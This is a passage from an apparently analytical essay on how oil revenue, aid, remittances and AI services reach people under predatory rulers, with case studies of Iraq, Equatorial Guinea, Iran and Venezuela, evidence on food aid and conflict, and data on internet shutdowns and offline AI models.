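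The UN had far more control over Iraq's oil money. It had banned Iraqi oil exports after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. Under the Oil-for-Food programme, which Iraq accepted in 1996, buyers paid for oil through a UN-controlled account at a French bank in New York. The UN spent the money on food, medicine and other approved goods, and on war compensation and its own costs.

The food reached almost everyone. Iraq's government handed out the imported food through tens of thousands of local agents, using a ration system it had set up in 1990. UN agencies distributed goods themselves only in the Kurdish north. According to the UN, the ration rose from about 1,200 calories per person per day in 1996 to about 2,200 in 2002, and child malnutrition in the centre and south fell by half.

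Dyson and Cetorelli (2017) concluded that Saddam Hussein's government had manipulated a 1999 survey of child mortality in Iraq, so other statistics from his rule call for some caution. But the fall in malnutrition is plausible, since the ration nearly doubled and many families depended on it for most of their food.

Saddam still managed to take money because the UN let him choose who bought the oil and who supplied the goods. In 2005, an inquiry led by Paul Volcker, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, explained how he did it. The official oil price was often low enough for buyers to make an easy profit, so from late 2000 Iraq demanded a surcharge on each barrel, paid outside the UN account, which brought in $229 million in total.

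Kickbacks on imports brought Iraq about $1.55 billion. For example, a company selling wheat worth $10 million could bill the UN account for $11 million and pay the extra $1 million to Iraq as a fee for "transport" or "after-sales service". The wheat would arrive and the invoice would match the payment, but the account would have $1 million less for other goods.

Together, the surcharges and kickbacks came to 2.8% of the $64.2 billion in oil sales. That is a low leakage rate for a programme run with a predatory ruler, but it excludes Iraq's income from smuggling oil to its neighbours, which bypassed the UN account and its protection. The inquiry put that income at nearly $11 billion between 1991 and 2003, about six times what Iraq took in surcharges and kickbacks.

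### Equatorial Guinea: an account in Washington

Equatorial Guinea began producing large amounts of oil in the 1990s, and by 2008 its economy produced roughly $20,000 per person, among the highest figures in Africa. President Teodoro Obiang had ruled since a coup in 1979. As the earlier comparison with Oman showed, infant mortality still remained very high. Human Rights Watch found that the government spent only a few percent of its budget on health and education. It spent far more on construction, which benefited companies that senior officials partly owned.

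Some of the oil money was held abroad. In 2004 a US Senate investigation reported that oil companies had paid into a government account at Riggs Bank in Washington. Withdrawals needed signatures from Obiang and either his son or his nephew. About $35 million went from the account to two companies with accounts in places that protect bank secrecy.

The account therefore moved the money abroad but left it under Obiang's control. Riggs could have questioned the payments, but Equatorial Guinea was its largest customer.

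### Iran: cash for almost everyone

Iran's government paid its people without any outsider controlling the money. For decades it had sold them fuel far below the export price. On December 19, 2010, it sharply raised the prices of fuel, electricity and bread. In return, it paid about 455,000 rials a month, then worth roughly $45, for each member of every household that applied. More than 90% of the population soon received the money.

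In *Cash Transfers and Labor Supply* (2018), Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei put the payments at 29% of the median household's income. They found no evidence that the payments made people work less overall.

*Fiscal Policy, Inequality, and Poverty in Iran*, by Enami, Lustig and Taqdiri, estimates that in 2011–12 taxes and transfers together lowered the poverty rate from 44% to 23% in rural areas and from 13% to 5% in cities, mostly because of the cash transfers. But the estimate compares incomes with and without the transfers after fuel prices had risen. Part of the money only offset the higher fuel prices, so the whole reform must have reduced poverty by less.

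The government chose this policy because cheap fuel was using up oil it could have exported. The IMF estimated that the higher prices removed close to $60 billion a year in subsidies. Raising prices without compensation would have been dangerous. Crowds had burned petrol stations when the government rationed petrol in 2007, and huge protests had followed the disputed 2009 presidential election.

Officials first planned to pay only poorer households, but so many people objected to how the government had classified them that it opened the programme to everyone. It deposited the first payments before prices rose but didn't let people withdraw the money until afterwards, and there was little unrest.

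Iran's rulers were therefore replacing one benefit with another, which is easier for rulers to accept than giving up money they have been keeping. Rich families had gained most from the old fuel subsidy because they used more fuel, so replacing it with equal payments favoured the poor.

The payment lost most of its value because the government didn't raise it with prices. Prices more than doubled in the first four years, and by early 2022 the same 455,000 rials bought less than a tenth of what it had at the start. Sanctions and a collapsing currency caused much of the inflation. The programme probably added to it, because the payments cost more than the higher fuel prices brought in and the government borrowed from the central bank to cover the gap.

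Inflation let the government take back most of the benefit without collecting it directly. Stopping the payments openly would have been harder. When the government asked better-off people to give them up in 2014, about 73 million people signed up again.

In November 2019 the government suddenly raised petrol prices before people had received the new payments it announced. Protests spread across the country, and security forces killed hundreds of people. The rulers had been generous in 2010 because they feared unrest, but they were also willing to suppress it by force.

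### Should governments give the oil money away?

Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. The payment has ranged from a few hundred dollars to more than $3,000. The state's constitution protects the fund's principal but not the dividend, as the Alaska Supreme Court confirmed in 2017 after the governor cut the dividend by about half. Alaskans can vote out politicians who cut the dividend, a protection Iranians lacked as inflation reduced the value of their payments.

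Todd Moss of the Center for Global Development wants poor countries to copy the idea. In *Oil to Cash* (2011) and a 2015 book with Caroline Lambert and Stephanie Majerowicz, he proposes that governments pay oil income directly to citizens in equal, regular amounts and then tax some of it back.

The tax is meant to change politics. Few people know how much oil money their government receives, so they may not notice when some of it disappears, but everyone would notice a smaller payment. People who pay tax may also watch how the government spends it. The proposal is therefore a response to the resource curse, in which oil income frees rulers from depending on their people's work.

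One objection is that a poor country may need roads and power stations more than extra household spending. The economist Paul Collier has argued that poor countries should turn resource income into investment. The argument is strong where the government would build useful roads, but much weaker in a country like Equatorial Guinea, where construction enriched officials.

The money may also be too little to replace wages, and the tax may be hard to collect from people who work informally. But the most serious objection under a predatory elite is that the rulers have no reason to adopt the plan. Moss suggests acting when a country has just found oil, before anyone has grown rich from it, or when a leader wants to be popular. Those conditions don't help people whose rulers already live on oil money.

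Iran nearly carried out the first half of the plan, although it funded the payments from domestic fuel sales rather than exports. People knew exactly what they were owed, and almost all of them received it, but this didn't make the government accountable to them.

### Venezuela: the United States holds the account

US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3, 2026, and his vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president. The United States has controlled the proceeds of Venezuela's oil exports since that month. In June, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Took Over Venezuela’s Oil Industry* reported that the same ruling elite remained in power and that there were more than four hundred political prisoners.

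Buyers of Venezuelan oil pay into an account that the US Treasury manages. The first $500 million went through a bank in Qatar, which kept it safe from Venezuela's creditors while the Treasury set up its own account, according to EFE's *El Gobierno de Trump gestionó 12.000 millones de dólares del petróleo* (2026). Venezuela's central bank must request each release of money and state its purpose.

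The US government hired the accounting firm KPMG to report on the account. KPMG found that the account had received $12.26 billion by the end of September, mostly from oil, and had sent almost 99% of it back to Venezuela (Lee and Goodman, 2026, *US returns over $12 billion in oil proceeds to Venezuela*). About $133 million paid directly for goods and services for the government, including dialysis equipment, vaccine debts and an American law firm.

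Nearly all the rest went to Venezuelan commercial banks, which sold the dollars to businesses and individuals. When the central bank sells dollars to these banks, it collects bolívars that the government can use to pay wages. The same oil money can pay for both an importer's machinery and a teacher's salary, so an auditor has to follow the dollars and the bolívars to know who benefited.

KPMG did not identify who ultimately received the dollars. In December, *Venezuela Oil Fund Transfers Raise Bank AML Concerns, NYT Says* (Kurunç, 2026) summarised a New York Times investigation into the transfers. Citibank and a digital bank called Erebor had refused to process some of them. People familiar with the requests said some of the money was meant for organisations with no board or business history, and bank officials feared these were shell companies. The US Treasury denied asking for transfers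 to shell companies and said it had never told banks to ignore compliance concerns.

Venezuela's government said that $14.71 billion of the $14.86 billion it had spent from oil and mining income in 2026 had gone to public-sector pay and pensions, according to Ciudad CCS's *Rodríguez*, published that November. KPMG's figures can't confirm or contradict this because they don't show what the government did with its bolívars.

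### What Venezuelan households received

The minimum monthly income of Venezuela's public workers rose from $161 in May 2025 to $190 in March 2026 and $240 in May 2026 (The Rio Times, *Venezuela Minimum Income Jumps 26% to $240 But Base Salary Stays Frozen*, 2026). Delcy Rodríguez credited the March increase to extra income from selling fuel oil (CiberCuba, *Delcy Rodríguez announces salary increase in Venezuela for May*, 2026). Pensions rose to $70 a month (Holland & Knight, 2026).

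Most of this income comes from bonuses, which don't count towards pensions or severance pay and which a government can withdraw more easily than a wage. LatinNews' *Venezuela’s gov’t backtracks on minimum wage announcement* (2026) reports that the official minimum wage was still 130 bolívars, or 26 US cents, a month in May.

The increases also came after months of worker protests, according to Allwork.Space's *Venezuela Announces Pension, Minimum Income Raises As Worker Protests Intensify* (2026). Venezuela's rulers, like Iran's, had a reason to use money to calm the public.

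Prices are still rising quickly. Rodríguez said monthly inflation fell to 6.2% in October, the lowest in two years, according to The Rio Times' *Venezuela Says Inflation Fell to 6.2%* (2026). Even at that rate, prices would double in a year. Despite the dollar sales, the bolívar's official value also dropped 6.3% between October 1 and mid-November, according to The Rio Times' *US-Run Account Props Up Venezuela's Bolívar* (2026).

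Researchers at the Andrés Bello Catholic University (UCAB) reported in September that the recovery had not yet substantially changed people's lives. Seven in ten households were poor and about a third were extremely poor, according to Runrun.es' *Siete de cada diez hogares venezolanos siguen siendo pobres* (2026). Crónica Uno's *ENCOVI 2025* gives nearly the same rates from a 2025 household survey, 68.5% and 31.7%. If the researchers were reusing that survey, their figures don't show whether poverty changed after January. Two earthquakes that killed 6,300 people in June also make it harder to judge the effect of the oil money.

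Venezuela has about 28.5 million people, according to UCAB's *Encuesta Nacional sobre Condiciones de Vida 2025* (2026). If an oil-to-cash program split the $12.26 billion equally among them, each person would get $430 over nine months, or about $48 a month. A family of four would get $191 a month, but a family needed $940 a month for basic goods in September, according to Confirmado's *Una familia venezolana necesita 940 dólares al mes para cubrir bienes básicos* (2026).

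That would be a large gain for a family with nobody on the public payroll, but the government would need another way to pay its teachers and nurses. The United States has shown that it can pay Venezuelans individually. In 2020 it helped send frozen state money to nearly 60,000 health workers through a phone app. The present arrangement handles hundreds of times as much money, and far less is publicly known about who receives it.

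### Who could stop the money?

| Country | Who controlled the money | Who could stop it | What reached people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chad | An outside account at first, then increasingly the government | The World Bank, briefly | Little lasting reduction in poverty |
| Iraq | The UN | The UN Security Council | Food for almost everyone |
| Equatorial Guinea | The president and his relatives | In practice, only they could | Very little of the oil wealth |
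| Iran | The government | The government | Cash for almost everyone, then mostly lost to inflation |
| Venezuela | The US Treasury | The US government | Higher public pay, effect on poverty unknown |

Keeping money abroad helps only if someone other than the ruler decides when to release it. Equatorial Guinea's account was in Washington, but Obiang could sign for withdrawals. The UN had to approve the release of Iraq's money, and most of it paid for real goods. Saddam made his illegal profits from what he still controlled, by choosing which companies Iraq dealt with and smuggling oil outside the UN's control.

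The outsider must also be able to keep the money frozen when the ruler threatens to retaliate. The World Bank froze Chad's account, but Déby could threaten to stop the oil, and his government soon had enough income to do without the Bank. The United States has more leverage over Venezuela because nearly all the export money passes through its account. But it has approved almost everything, and besides wanting the money to help Venezuelans, it wants the oil to keep flowing and the country to stay calm. An outsider that can stop payments will protect households only if it cares enough about them to use that power.

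A ruler's fear of unrest can also help oil money reach ordinary people. Iran had no outsider monitoring its payments, and Saddam wanted the rations to arrive. Both governments feared how people would react if they suddenly lost cheap fuel or food. But a frightened ruler needs to pay only enough to prevent unrest, and he can pay less when the danger passes or repression becomes cheaper.

A ruler could not stop income from foreign AI companies at its source, which would give an outside payer one advantage that the World Bank lacked in Chad. But he could still refuse to let the money reach his people. Saddam Hussein rejected the UN's first offers to let him sell oil for food in 1991, and the two sides did not agree on a programme until 1996. Most of those who went hungry in the meantime were ordinary Iraqis. The eventual programme left Saddam free to choose the buyers and suppliers.

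## Does help that arrives keep the ruler in power?

The Oil-for-Food programme fed most Iraqis, but Saddam Hussein stayed in power until a foreign army removed him in 2003. Help can reach the people it is meant for and still strengthen their ruler by saving him money, supplying his soldiers, or giving him something to threaten people with.

### What the ruler no longer has to pay for

In 2019 the Afghan government spent about 20 billion afghanis on its health ministry. In 2022 the Taliban spent 2 billion on it, according to SIGAR, while the army, police and intelligence service accounted for more than 60% of the government's operating budget.

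Only some of this fall can be budget substitution, since part of it happened because foreign money no longer went through the ministry. Donors had financed much of the old government's budget, and after the takeover they paid UN agencies and charities to run clinics instead.

A payment to teachers is a clearer example. In the winter of 2022 UNICEF, the UN children's agency, gave almost 200,000 teachers a supplement worth two months' salary. The Taliban then withheld the same amount from their pay, so the teachers were no better off and the Taliban saved two months of wages. The Taliban also kept girls out of school, although some people had argued that helping to pay for schools would encourage the Taliban to let them back in.

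SIGAR cites a University of Washington estimate that governments across many countries cut their own health spending by between 43 cents and $1.14 for each dollar of health aid. In the worked example near the start, 43 cents of each dollar remained before subtracting such cuts. Subtracting 43 cents would leave no gain, and subtracting $1.14 would leave people 71 cents worse off per dollar of aid.

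However, that range applies only to aid paid to governments. The study behind it, *Public Financing of Health in Developing Countries* (Lu, Schneider and colleagues, 2010), found that governments spent more of their own money on health when aid went to non-governmental organisations. *Does Development Assistance for Health Really Displace Government Health Spending?* (Batniji and Bendavid, 2012) re-examined the data and argued that the evidence that aid displaces government spending was too fragile to guide policy. Governments do sometimes keep the money that aid saves them, as the Taliban did, but nobody has a dependable figure for how much they usually keep.

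The harm also depends on what the withdrawn money was buying and what the government buys instead. When Ugandan schools received 13% of their grant, cancelling a dollar of it would have cost pupils about 13 cents and local officials the rest. A government that spends less on clinics might use the savings to build roads. South Sudan's government made a worse choice after independence, spending 44% of its budget on the security forces and 11% on health, education and humanitarian affairs combined. More than 80% of the defence money went on pay and allowances, which helped to keep the forces loyal.

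### Food aid and civil war

Aid can also supply an army directly. During Nigeria's civil war in the late 1960s, the rebel leader Odumegwu Ojukwu let relief into besieged Biafra only on his planes. He charged aid agencies for the flights, filled the spare space with weapons, and fed his soldiers with some of the food. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, Hutu extremists taxed refugees in camps near Goma, in what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo. They used the money to rebuild their militia, which then raided Rwanda and helped start two wars in Congo.

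Nunn and Qian (2014), in *US Food Aid and Civil Conflict*, recount both cases and ask whether they are typical. A simple comparison of countries can't answer this, because war causes hunger and so brings in food aid. Nunn and Qian needed increases in aid that had nothing to do with the recipient, and they found them in American farm policy. After a good wheat harvest, the US government buys the surplus to support prices and ships much of it abroad the following year.

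The study covered 125 countries from 1971 to 2006 and defined a conflict year as one with at least 25 battle deaths. If food aid fuels war, conflict should rise after a large American harvest, and rise more in countries that regularly receive American food than in those that rarely do.

An extra 1,000 tonnes of wheat aid, worth about $275,000, raised the chance of civil conflict that year by 0.25 percentage points. For a country receiving the average amount, a 10% increase in food aid raised the chance by 0.7 points, from an average of 17.6%. Food aid seemed to prolong small wars, mainly in countries that had recently had one, and had little effect on whether new wars began.

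If the estimate held for an entire average shipment, $7.6 million worth of wheat would raise the chance of conflict by about 7 percentage points. That seems implausibly large for so little food, even if soldiers steal most of it.

### A trend shared with cassette tapes

Christian and Barrett (2022), in *Spurious Regressions and Panel IV Estimation*, argue that the result is a coincidence of timing. American wheat production rose and then fell between 1971 and 2006, and so did the number of conflicts. Nunn and Qian's method treats each year as an independent observation. But if harvests and wars both change slowly, 36 years may contain only one or two independent episodes, and two slow trends can easily rise and fall together by chance.

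Global sales of music cassettes followed the same curve. When Christian and Barrett replaced wheat harvests with cassette sales in a simplified version of the test, the test appeared to show that food aid causes war, with an even more precise estimate than the one from wheat. When they instead compared year-to-year changes, which removes slow trends, the wheat estimate became negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

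Nunn and Qian's full method guards against this by comparing regular with occasional recipients, which cancels out any trend that affects both groups equally. But the worldwide rise and fall in civil war probably affected them unequally. If it was steeper in the countries that regularly received American food, the trend would still look like an effect of aid.

Chu, Henderson and Wang (2017) had reproduced the original finding with a more flexible statistical model, but it doesn't solve the problem of shared trends. The critique later passed peer review and appeared in *The Economic Journal* as Christian and Barrett (2024). The critique is more convincing than the original finding, and the 0.25-point estimate is not a sound basis for policy. But Christian and Barrett don't claim that food aid is harmless. Biafra and Goma remain good evidence that food aid can sustain an armed force, and its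 average effect on war is unknown.

Aid can also do political harm in a country that stays at peace. From 1973, Gulf states used their oil income to give generous grants to poorer Muslim governments. According to SFU Beedie, a Canadian business school, the economists Eric Werker and Faisal Ahmed found that this money helped those governments hold off rebellions by paying for repression, which made opponents more hesitant to rise up.

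### Venezuela's food boxes and fatherland card

A ruler who controls people's food can demand loyalty in return. In Zimbabwe in 2003, Human Rights Watch documented cases in which people had to show a ruling-party membership card to get government food aid.

Venezuela built a more elaborate system. In 2016, as food disappeared from the shops, Nicolás Maduro's government began selling boxes of heavily subsidised rice, pasta, oil and other staples through local committees that included ruling-party activists. In January 2017 it introduced the "fatherland card", an identity card with a code that officials could scan. The government used the card to register people for cash bonuses and other benefits, and by late 2018 it counted about 18 million holders, more than half the population.

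During the May 2018 presidential election, party workers at "red points" near polling stations scanned the cards of people who had come to vote. Maduro had talked of a prize for cardholders who voted. The scan could not show how anyone had voted, but people who relied on the food box had no way of knowing what the government could see. The UN human rights office reported in 2019 that local party organisations managed the lists of beneficiaries and monitored the beneficiaries' political activity.

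Venezuelans also had reason to fear government lists. In 2004 the government circulated the names of several million people who had petitioned for a vote to remove Hugo Chávez, Maduro's predecessor. *The Price of Political Opposition* (Hsieh, Miguel and colleagues, 2011) matched those names with household surveys. After the list came out, the signers' earnings fell by 5% and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. This is evidence that people were punished for opposing the government, and it helps explain why they would take an implied threat to their food seriously. The study doesn't measure how many people the card pushed to vote.

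The card had limited power over voters. Official turnout was 46%, and Maduro received about 6.2 million votes, roughly a third of the number of cardholders. The main opposition parties had called for a boycott, so many people who stayed at home were defying him.

The boxes were Maduro's own programme, but foreign cash would need a list of recipients too. A ruler who can strike names off that list can make the payment look like a favour from him, even if foreigners fund all of it. That would be harder with a payment everyone receives automatically than with a box that a neighbour on the local committee can withhold.

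### Does money from relatives weaken a ruler?

Remittances, the money migrants send home, give some idea of what happens when a ruler doesn't choose who gets paid. *Migrant remittances* (Salcedo, 2025) reports forecasts that low- and middle-income countries would receive $685 billion in remittances in 2024, more than foreign aid and foreign direct investment combined.

*The Perils of Unearned Foreign Income* (Ahmed 2012) concludes that aid and remittances help autocrats stay in power. Across 97 countries between 1975 and 2004, governments in the more autocratic countries were less likely to fall or face serious unrest when their countries received more of both. The explanation is budget substitution. If a family uses money from a son abroad to pay a private doctor, the government can neglect the local clinic and give the savings to its supporters.

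Ahmed also used changes in the oil price, which affected how much money the Gulf sent to poor Muslim countries for reasons unrelated to those countries' politics. But the oil price made one very large rise and fall during those decades, so this result could have the same problem that Christian and Barrett found with wheat.

Abel Escribà-Folch, Covadonga Meseguer and Joseph Wright reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Remittances and Democratization* (2015). Some autocracies depend on a ruling party that hands out jobs, food and favours to much of the population. They argue that families with money from abroad need those favours less, which weakens the party's hold on them. They find evidence that remittances promote democracy in some dictatorships, especially party-based ones.

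Money can also pay for opposition. *Remittances and Protest in Dictatorships* (Escribà-Folch, Meseguer and Wright, 2018) finds that remittances make protests against autocrats more likely. In surveys from eight undemocratic African countries, people who received remittances were more likely than others to protest in areas that favoured the opposition, but not in areas that supported the government. The money seems to have helped people act on views they already held.

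Both sides could be right. A remittance makes the family more independent, but it also makes it easier for the government to cut spending, and which effect matters more depends on how the ruler stays in power. A party that buys millions of votes has a lot to lose when voters can afford to refuse. A general who depends on a small group of supporters (a small "winning coalition" in selectorate theory) never bought those voters' support, so he loses little and can spend the savings on his officers. Ahmed's main result averages over both kinds of autocracy.

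People may also credit the ruler for help he didn't provide. Repeated interviews with the same Kyrgyz citizens from 2010 to 2013 showed that when remittances rose, people felt better off and wrongly gave their government some of the credit.

Wright's examples of remittances helping to bring down a government come from countries where people had some freedom to vote or protest. Salcedo reports that he cites Mexico, where the ruling party lost a fair election in 2000, and Burkina Faso, where protests forced out Blaise Compaoré in 2014. Under the Taliban or in North Korea, people cannot vote the ruler out, and protest is far more dangerous. North Korean officials also share in remittances through bribes. The research gives little reason to expect that cash would weaken such a ruler's hold on power.

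In Democracy Paradox's *Joseph Wright and Abel Escribà-Folch on Migration's Potential to Topple Dictatorships* (2022), Wright says that foreign money shifts power towards whoever controls it. By that standard, a large cash programme would fall between aid to a government and a remittance. The recipients would decide how to spend the money, but the ruler might decide who received it and could threaten to end the programme.

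### Feeding people at the price of helping their ruler

Suppose food aid keeps people alive but also helps keep in power the ruler who made them poor. The case for stopping it is that if he lasts five years longer, other people will go hungry or die in his prisons. Nobody can yet name those people, but their lives matter as much as the lives of the people being fed today. Donors may give too much weight to the people being fed because they can see them.

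In the Goma camps, for example, aid workers fed refugees, but also the men who had organised a genocide and were preparing to fight again. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, pulled out in late 1994. Other sections stayed longer because most of the people in the camps were civilians who needed care.

The argument for withdrawing aid depends on how much longer the aid keeps the ruler in power. Suppose, using invented numbers, that aid saves 20,000 lives a year and the ruler causes 50,000 more deaths a year than his successor would. A year of aid then leads to more deaths than it prevents if it extends his rule by more than 0.4 years, or about five months. If the ruler were less deadly, or his successor almost as bad, aid would have to extend his rule for longer to do net harm.

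It is hard to show that ordinary relief keeps a ruler in power. Relief is fairly certain to save lives, but its effect on the ruler's survival is a guess, and the best-known attempt to measure the effect of food aid on war has probably failed. Hunger doesn't reliably bring rulers down either. North Korea's government, for example, survived the famine of the 1990s.

A ruler can also decide who bears the loss. A former UN official told SIGAR that warring parties put soldiers first and children last, the opposite of aid workers' priorities. If donors withdraw food, the army will probably be the last to go hungry. If Escribà-Folch and colleagues are right that money helps people protest, making them poorer could also make them less able to remove their ruler.

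Another objection to withdrawing aid doesn't depend on predictions. Letting a child starve in the hope that her death will help bring down a government uses her, without her consent, as a means to someone else's end. Defenders of withdrawal can reply that donors are only declining to finance a tyrant, and that he is responsible for what follows. That reply is more convincing when the aid is cash for his treasury than when it is food that would have reached the child.

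On balance, the case for continuing aid is strong when food and medicine mostly reach people, even if the ruler saves some money as a result. It weakens when the aid sustains a force that is about to kill people, as at Goma, or when most of the benefit goes to the ruler. Similarly, one of SIGAR's interviewees on Afghanistan wasn't sure it was bad for diverted aid to feed the children of Taliban families, but saw "a big difference" between that and officials stealing fuel to make themselves rich.

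## Could AI services reach people where money cannot?

A ruler can exploit a cash programme by taking the money or choosing who gets it. Free medical advice, lessons or translation from an AI system would give him much less to take, because these services are nonrival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else.

AI advice is harder to take from people than money. A widow can't spend the $45 a soldier takes from her, but if he borrows her phone to ask about his sick child, she can still ask about hers an hour later. He can't resell the advice to neighbours who get it free, and rulers would find it a poor reward for a police chief.

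But a ruler can control the network that carries the service. He can block the service, make the provider censor it, read people's messages or charge for access. From July 2018 Uganda charged people 200 shillings a day, about five US cents, to use WhatsApp, Facebook and similar services. In 2021 it replaced the charge with a 12% tax on internet data. Such charges can only collect money that people get from other sources, so a family with no money loses the service without the ruler gaining any revenue.

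Budget substitution is possible too, for example if a ministry sacks teachers because children have an AI tutor.

### Who could use an AI service now

About 2 billion people are still offline, according to ITU (2026), the UN's telecommunications agency. In high-income countries 93% of people use the internet, but in low-income countries only 32% do, so even a perfect online service would miss about two-thirds of the people there.

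Mobile networks of 3G or better cover 97% of the world's population, but only 57% of people aged 10 and over in low-income countries own a mobile phone. In the least developed countries, a basic mobile data plan typically costs 6.1% of average income per person, three times the usual affordability target.

AI services could use less data than the web. In *Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (2025), Björkegren and colleagues studied a chatbot for teachers in Sierra Leone and found that loading an average web search result used about 3,000 times as much data as an AI answer. A service that people could phone and talk to would also reach some who can't read.

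Microsoft estimated in *Global AI Adoption in 2025* that about 14% of working-age people in the Global South used generative AI in the second half of that year, compared with 25% in the Global North. The United Arab Emirates, an autocracy, had the highest rate in the world, at 64%, so autocracy alone doesn't explain low use.

### How often rulers cut the network

The digital rights group Access Now counts internet shutdowns every year. *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) reports at least 313 in 52 countries in 2025, the most since the count began in 2016. Myanmar had 95 and India 65. Armed conflict was the most common trigger, with 125 shutdowns.

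A blocked app and a national blackout each count as one shutdown, so the total doesn't show how many people lost access or for how long. Blocking an app can still cut people off from AI services, because many aid projects run their chatbots on WhatsApp, which governments blocked 27 times that year.

Satellite internet such as SpaceX's Starlink works without local cables and phone masts, but the user needs a terminal. Authorities and armed groups cut satellite access 14 times in 2025, up from four in 2024. The Houthis ordered people in their part of Yemen to hand over their terminals. Syria's government confiscated equipment that had connected more than 5,000 people. In Chad, officials suddenly demanded permit fees for Starlink in two refugee camps that had no other internet service. The camps were offline for three days, which disrupted aid.

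### Iran's two blackouts in 2026

Iran cut its people off from the internet on January 8, 2026, as protests against the government spread. International traffic began to fall sharply in the early evening and almost stopped within about two hours, according to *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026). Most Iranian internet addresses remained visible to the rest of the world, but filters at the edge of the network stopped the traffic. This let officials readmit the users and services they chose.

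At first Iran's government also cut phone lines and the domestic network it had built to work without the global internet. It restored access for newsrooms and some businesses first. Broader access returned on January 27, but in mid-February traffic was still at 59% of its earlier level, according to Filterwatch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026).

A second blackout began after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28. SBS (2026) reported that access to the global internet stayed at roughly 1% of its pre-war level, while a slow domestic network carried state-controlled news and messaging. The blackout lasted 88 days, the longest national shutdown on record, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran begins lifting internet blockade after historic blackout* (2026). When it eased on May 26, the internet company Cloudflare (2026) measured traffic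 at only 40% of the year's peak.

Starlink terminals connected thousands of people during Iran's January blackout. Iran has about 90 million people, so even 90,000 users would have been one person in a thousand. A messaging app that ran on the domestic network helped far more people, hundreds of thousands and possibly millions. But it carried messages only within Iran, and the government could switch off the equipment it depended on.

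The terminals were also dangerous to own. After the June 2025 war with Israel, Iran made using Starlink a crime punishable by prison, and possibly by death if a court found that the user meant to act against the government. Iran later said it had disabled Starlink during the January protests, according to Noovo Info's *Accès internet* (2026). Thousands of people still got online, which suggests that it only partly succeeded.

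More Starlink terminals would make an internet blackout harder to impose. In September an Iranian deputy minister said that if Starlink spread widely, the state would have to cut the country's electricity to keep people offline in a crisis, according to Digital Impact Lab's *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (2026). Cutting the power would hurt the rulers far more than cutting the internet, but it would also stop people charging their phones.

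Filterwatch thinks economic losses helped push Iran's government to reopen parts of the internet in January. This fits Olson's argument that a ruler protects the output he taxes. But a government that can reconnect an exporter without reconnecting a village clinic can recover much of the revenue and still keep most people offline. Filterwatch had already described SIM cards that gave approved users unrestricted access. *The price of access*, a study based partly on interviews, describes how the war turned the country's internet into a tiered system in which people paid for better connections.

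### Where AI firms don't offer their services

People can also lose access because of decisions made abroad. In late 2025, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offered its services in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Some people in these countries disguise their location with a virtual private network (VPN), but this takes skill and often money, and doesn't work in a blackout.

Sanctions explain part of this. They require companies to check whom they serve and how they are paid, and a mistake can cost more than users in a poor country would bring in. The US Treasury has tried to make exceptions, and in September 2022 it widened a licence for internet services in Iran to explicitly include online learning and automated translation. ChatGPT came out two months later, so a cautious lawyer could still question whether the licence covers everything a general AI assistant does.

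Export rules affect hardware too. In October 2023 the United States began requiring a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country under an American arms embargo, including Afghanistan, Somalia, South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of Congo. The rule makes it harder for an aid agency to build a large AI data centre in these countries, though few organisations there could have afforded one anyway.

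When some AI providers don't serve a country, others can. Microsoft estimated that DeepSeek, a Chinese firm with a free chatbot, had around half the market in Cuba and Belarus. Users may get good medical advice from it, but Chinese law requires public AI services to follow the government's line on politics.

### Models that run without a connection

Some companies, including DeepSeek, publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who downloads these "open-weight" models can run them without the company's consent, and the company can't take them back.

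The best open-weight models are close to the best closed models. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). The leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI used a different index and found that the gap had averaged four months since January.

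Those models need far more memory than a villager's phone has. An earlier version, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Tunguz (2026). Engineers can often compress each weight to four bits, or half a byte, with some loss of quality. The memory needed for the weights alone is then easy to work out:

| Number of weights | Memory at four bits each | Machine that could hold them |
|---|---|---|
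| 4 billion | 2 GB | A recent mid-range phone |
| 30 billion | 15 GB | A laptop with plenty of memory |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 1,400 GB | One or more data-centre servers |

A lag of three months is therefore a poor guide to what a person can use during a blackout. A foreign agency could run Kimi on its own servers, but people would need the internet to reach it. A clinic could keep a smaller model on a laptop and share it over local Wi-Fi. A phone can hold only a much weaker model, though that may be enough for one narrow job.

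Farmers in East Africa already photograph cassava leaves and get a diagnosis with no signal, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Mrisho and colleagues (2020) tested one such app, PlantVillage Nuru, and found that it diagnosed cassava diseases correctly 65% of the time, compared with 40–58% for agricultural advisers and 18–31% for farmers.

People can also share a model on a hard drive without using a network, though a ruler who controls their devices can still block it. For years, Cubans have passed around drives with a weekly collection of films, programmes and software, and the government has mostly tolerated this. North Korea is much stricter. Researchers who examined its phones and tablets found that the devices reject files without an approved digital signature, and people caught distributing foreign media can face execution.

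### What trials have found

De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, tested an AI tutor in Benin City, Nigeria. They randomly offered secondary school pupils six weeks of after-school English sessions using Microsoft Copilot, with teachers guiding them. English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th to about the 59th percentile. But the comparison group got no extra sessions, so some of the gain may have come from the additional supervised study rather than the AI.

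In Kenya, Korom and colleagues (2025) studied an AI system that checked clinicians' notes during appointments and warned them of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the system. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not clearly differ between the two groups. OpenAI, whose model the clinics used, helped run the study.

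Both results are promising, and newer models are much more capable. But neither trial tested a service that replaced the teacher or the clinician, and people under a predatory ruler may have no clinician to check the AI's advice. Neither trial took place under a government that wanted to stop the service.

### What advice cannot replace

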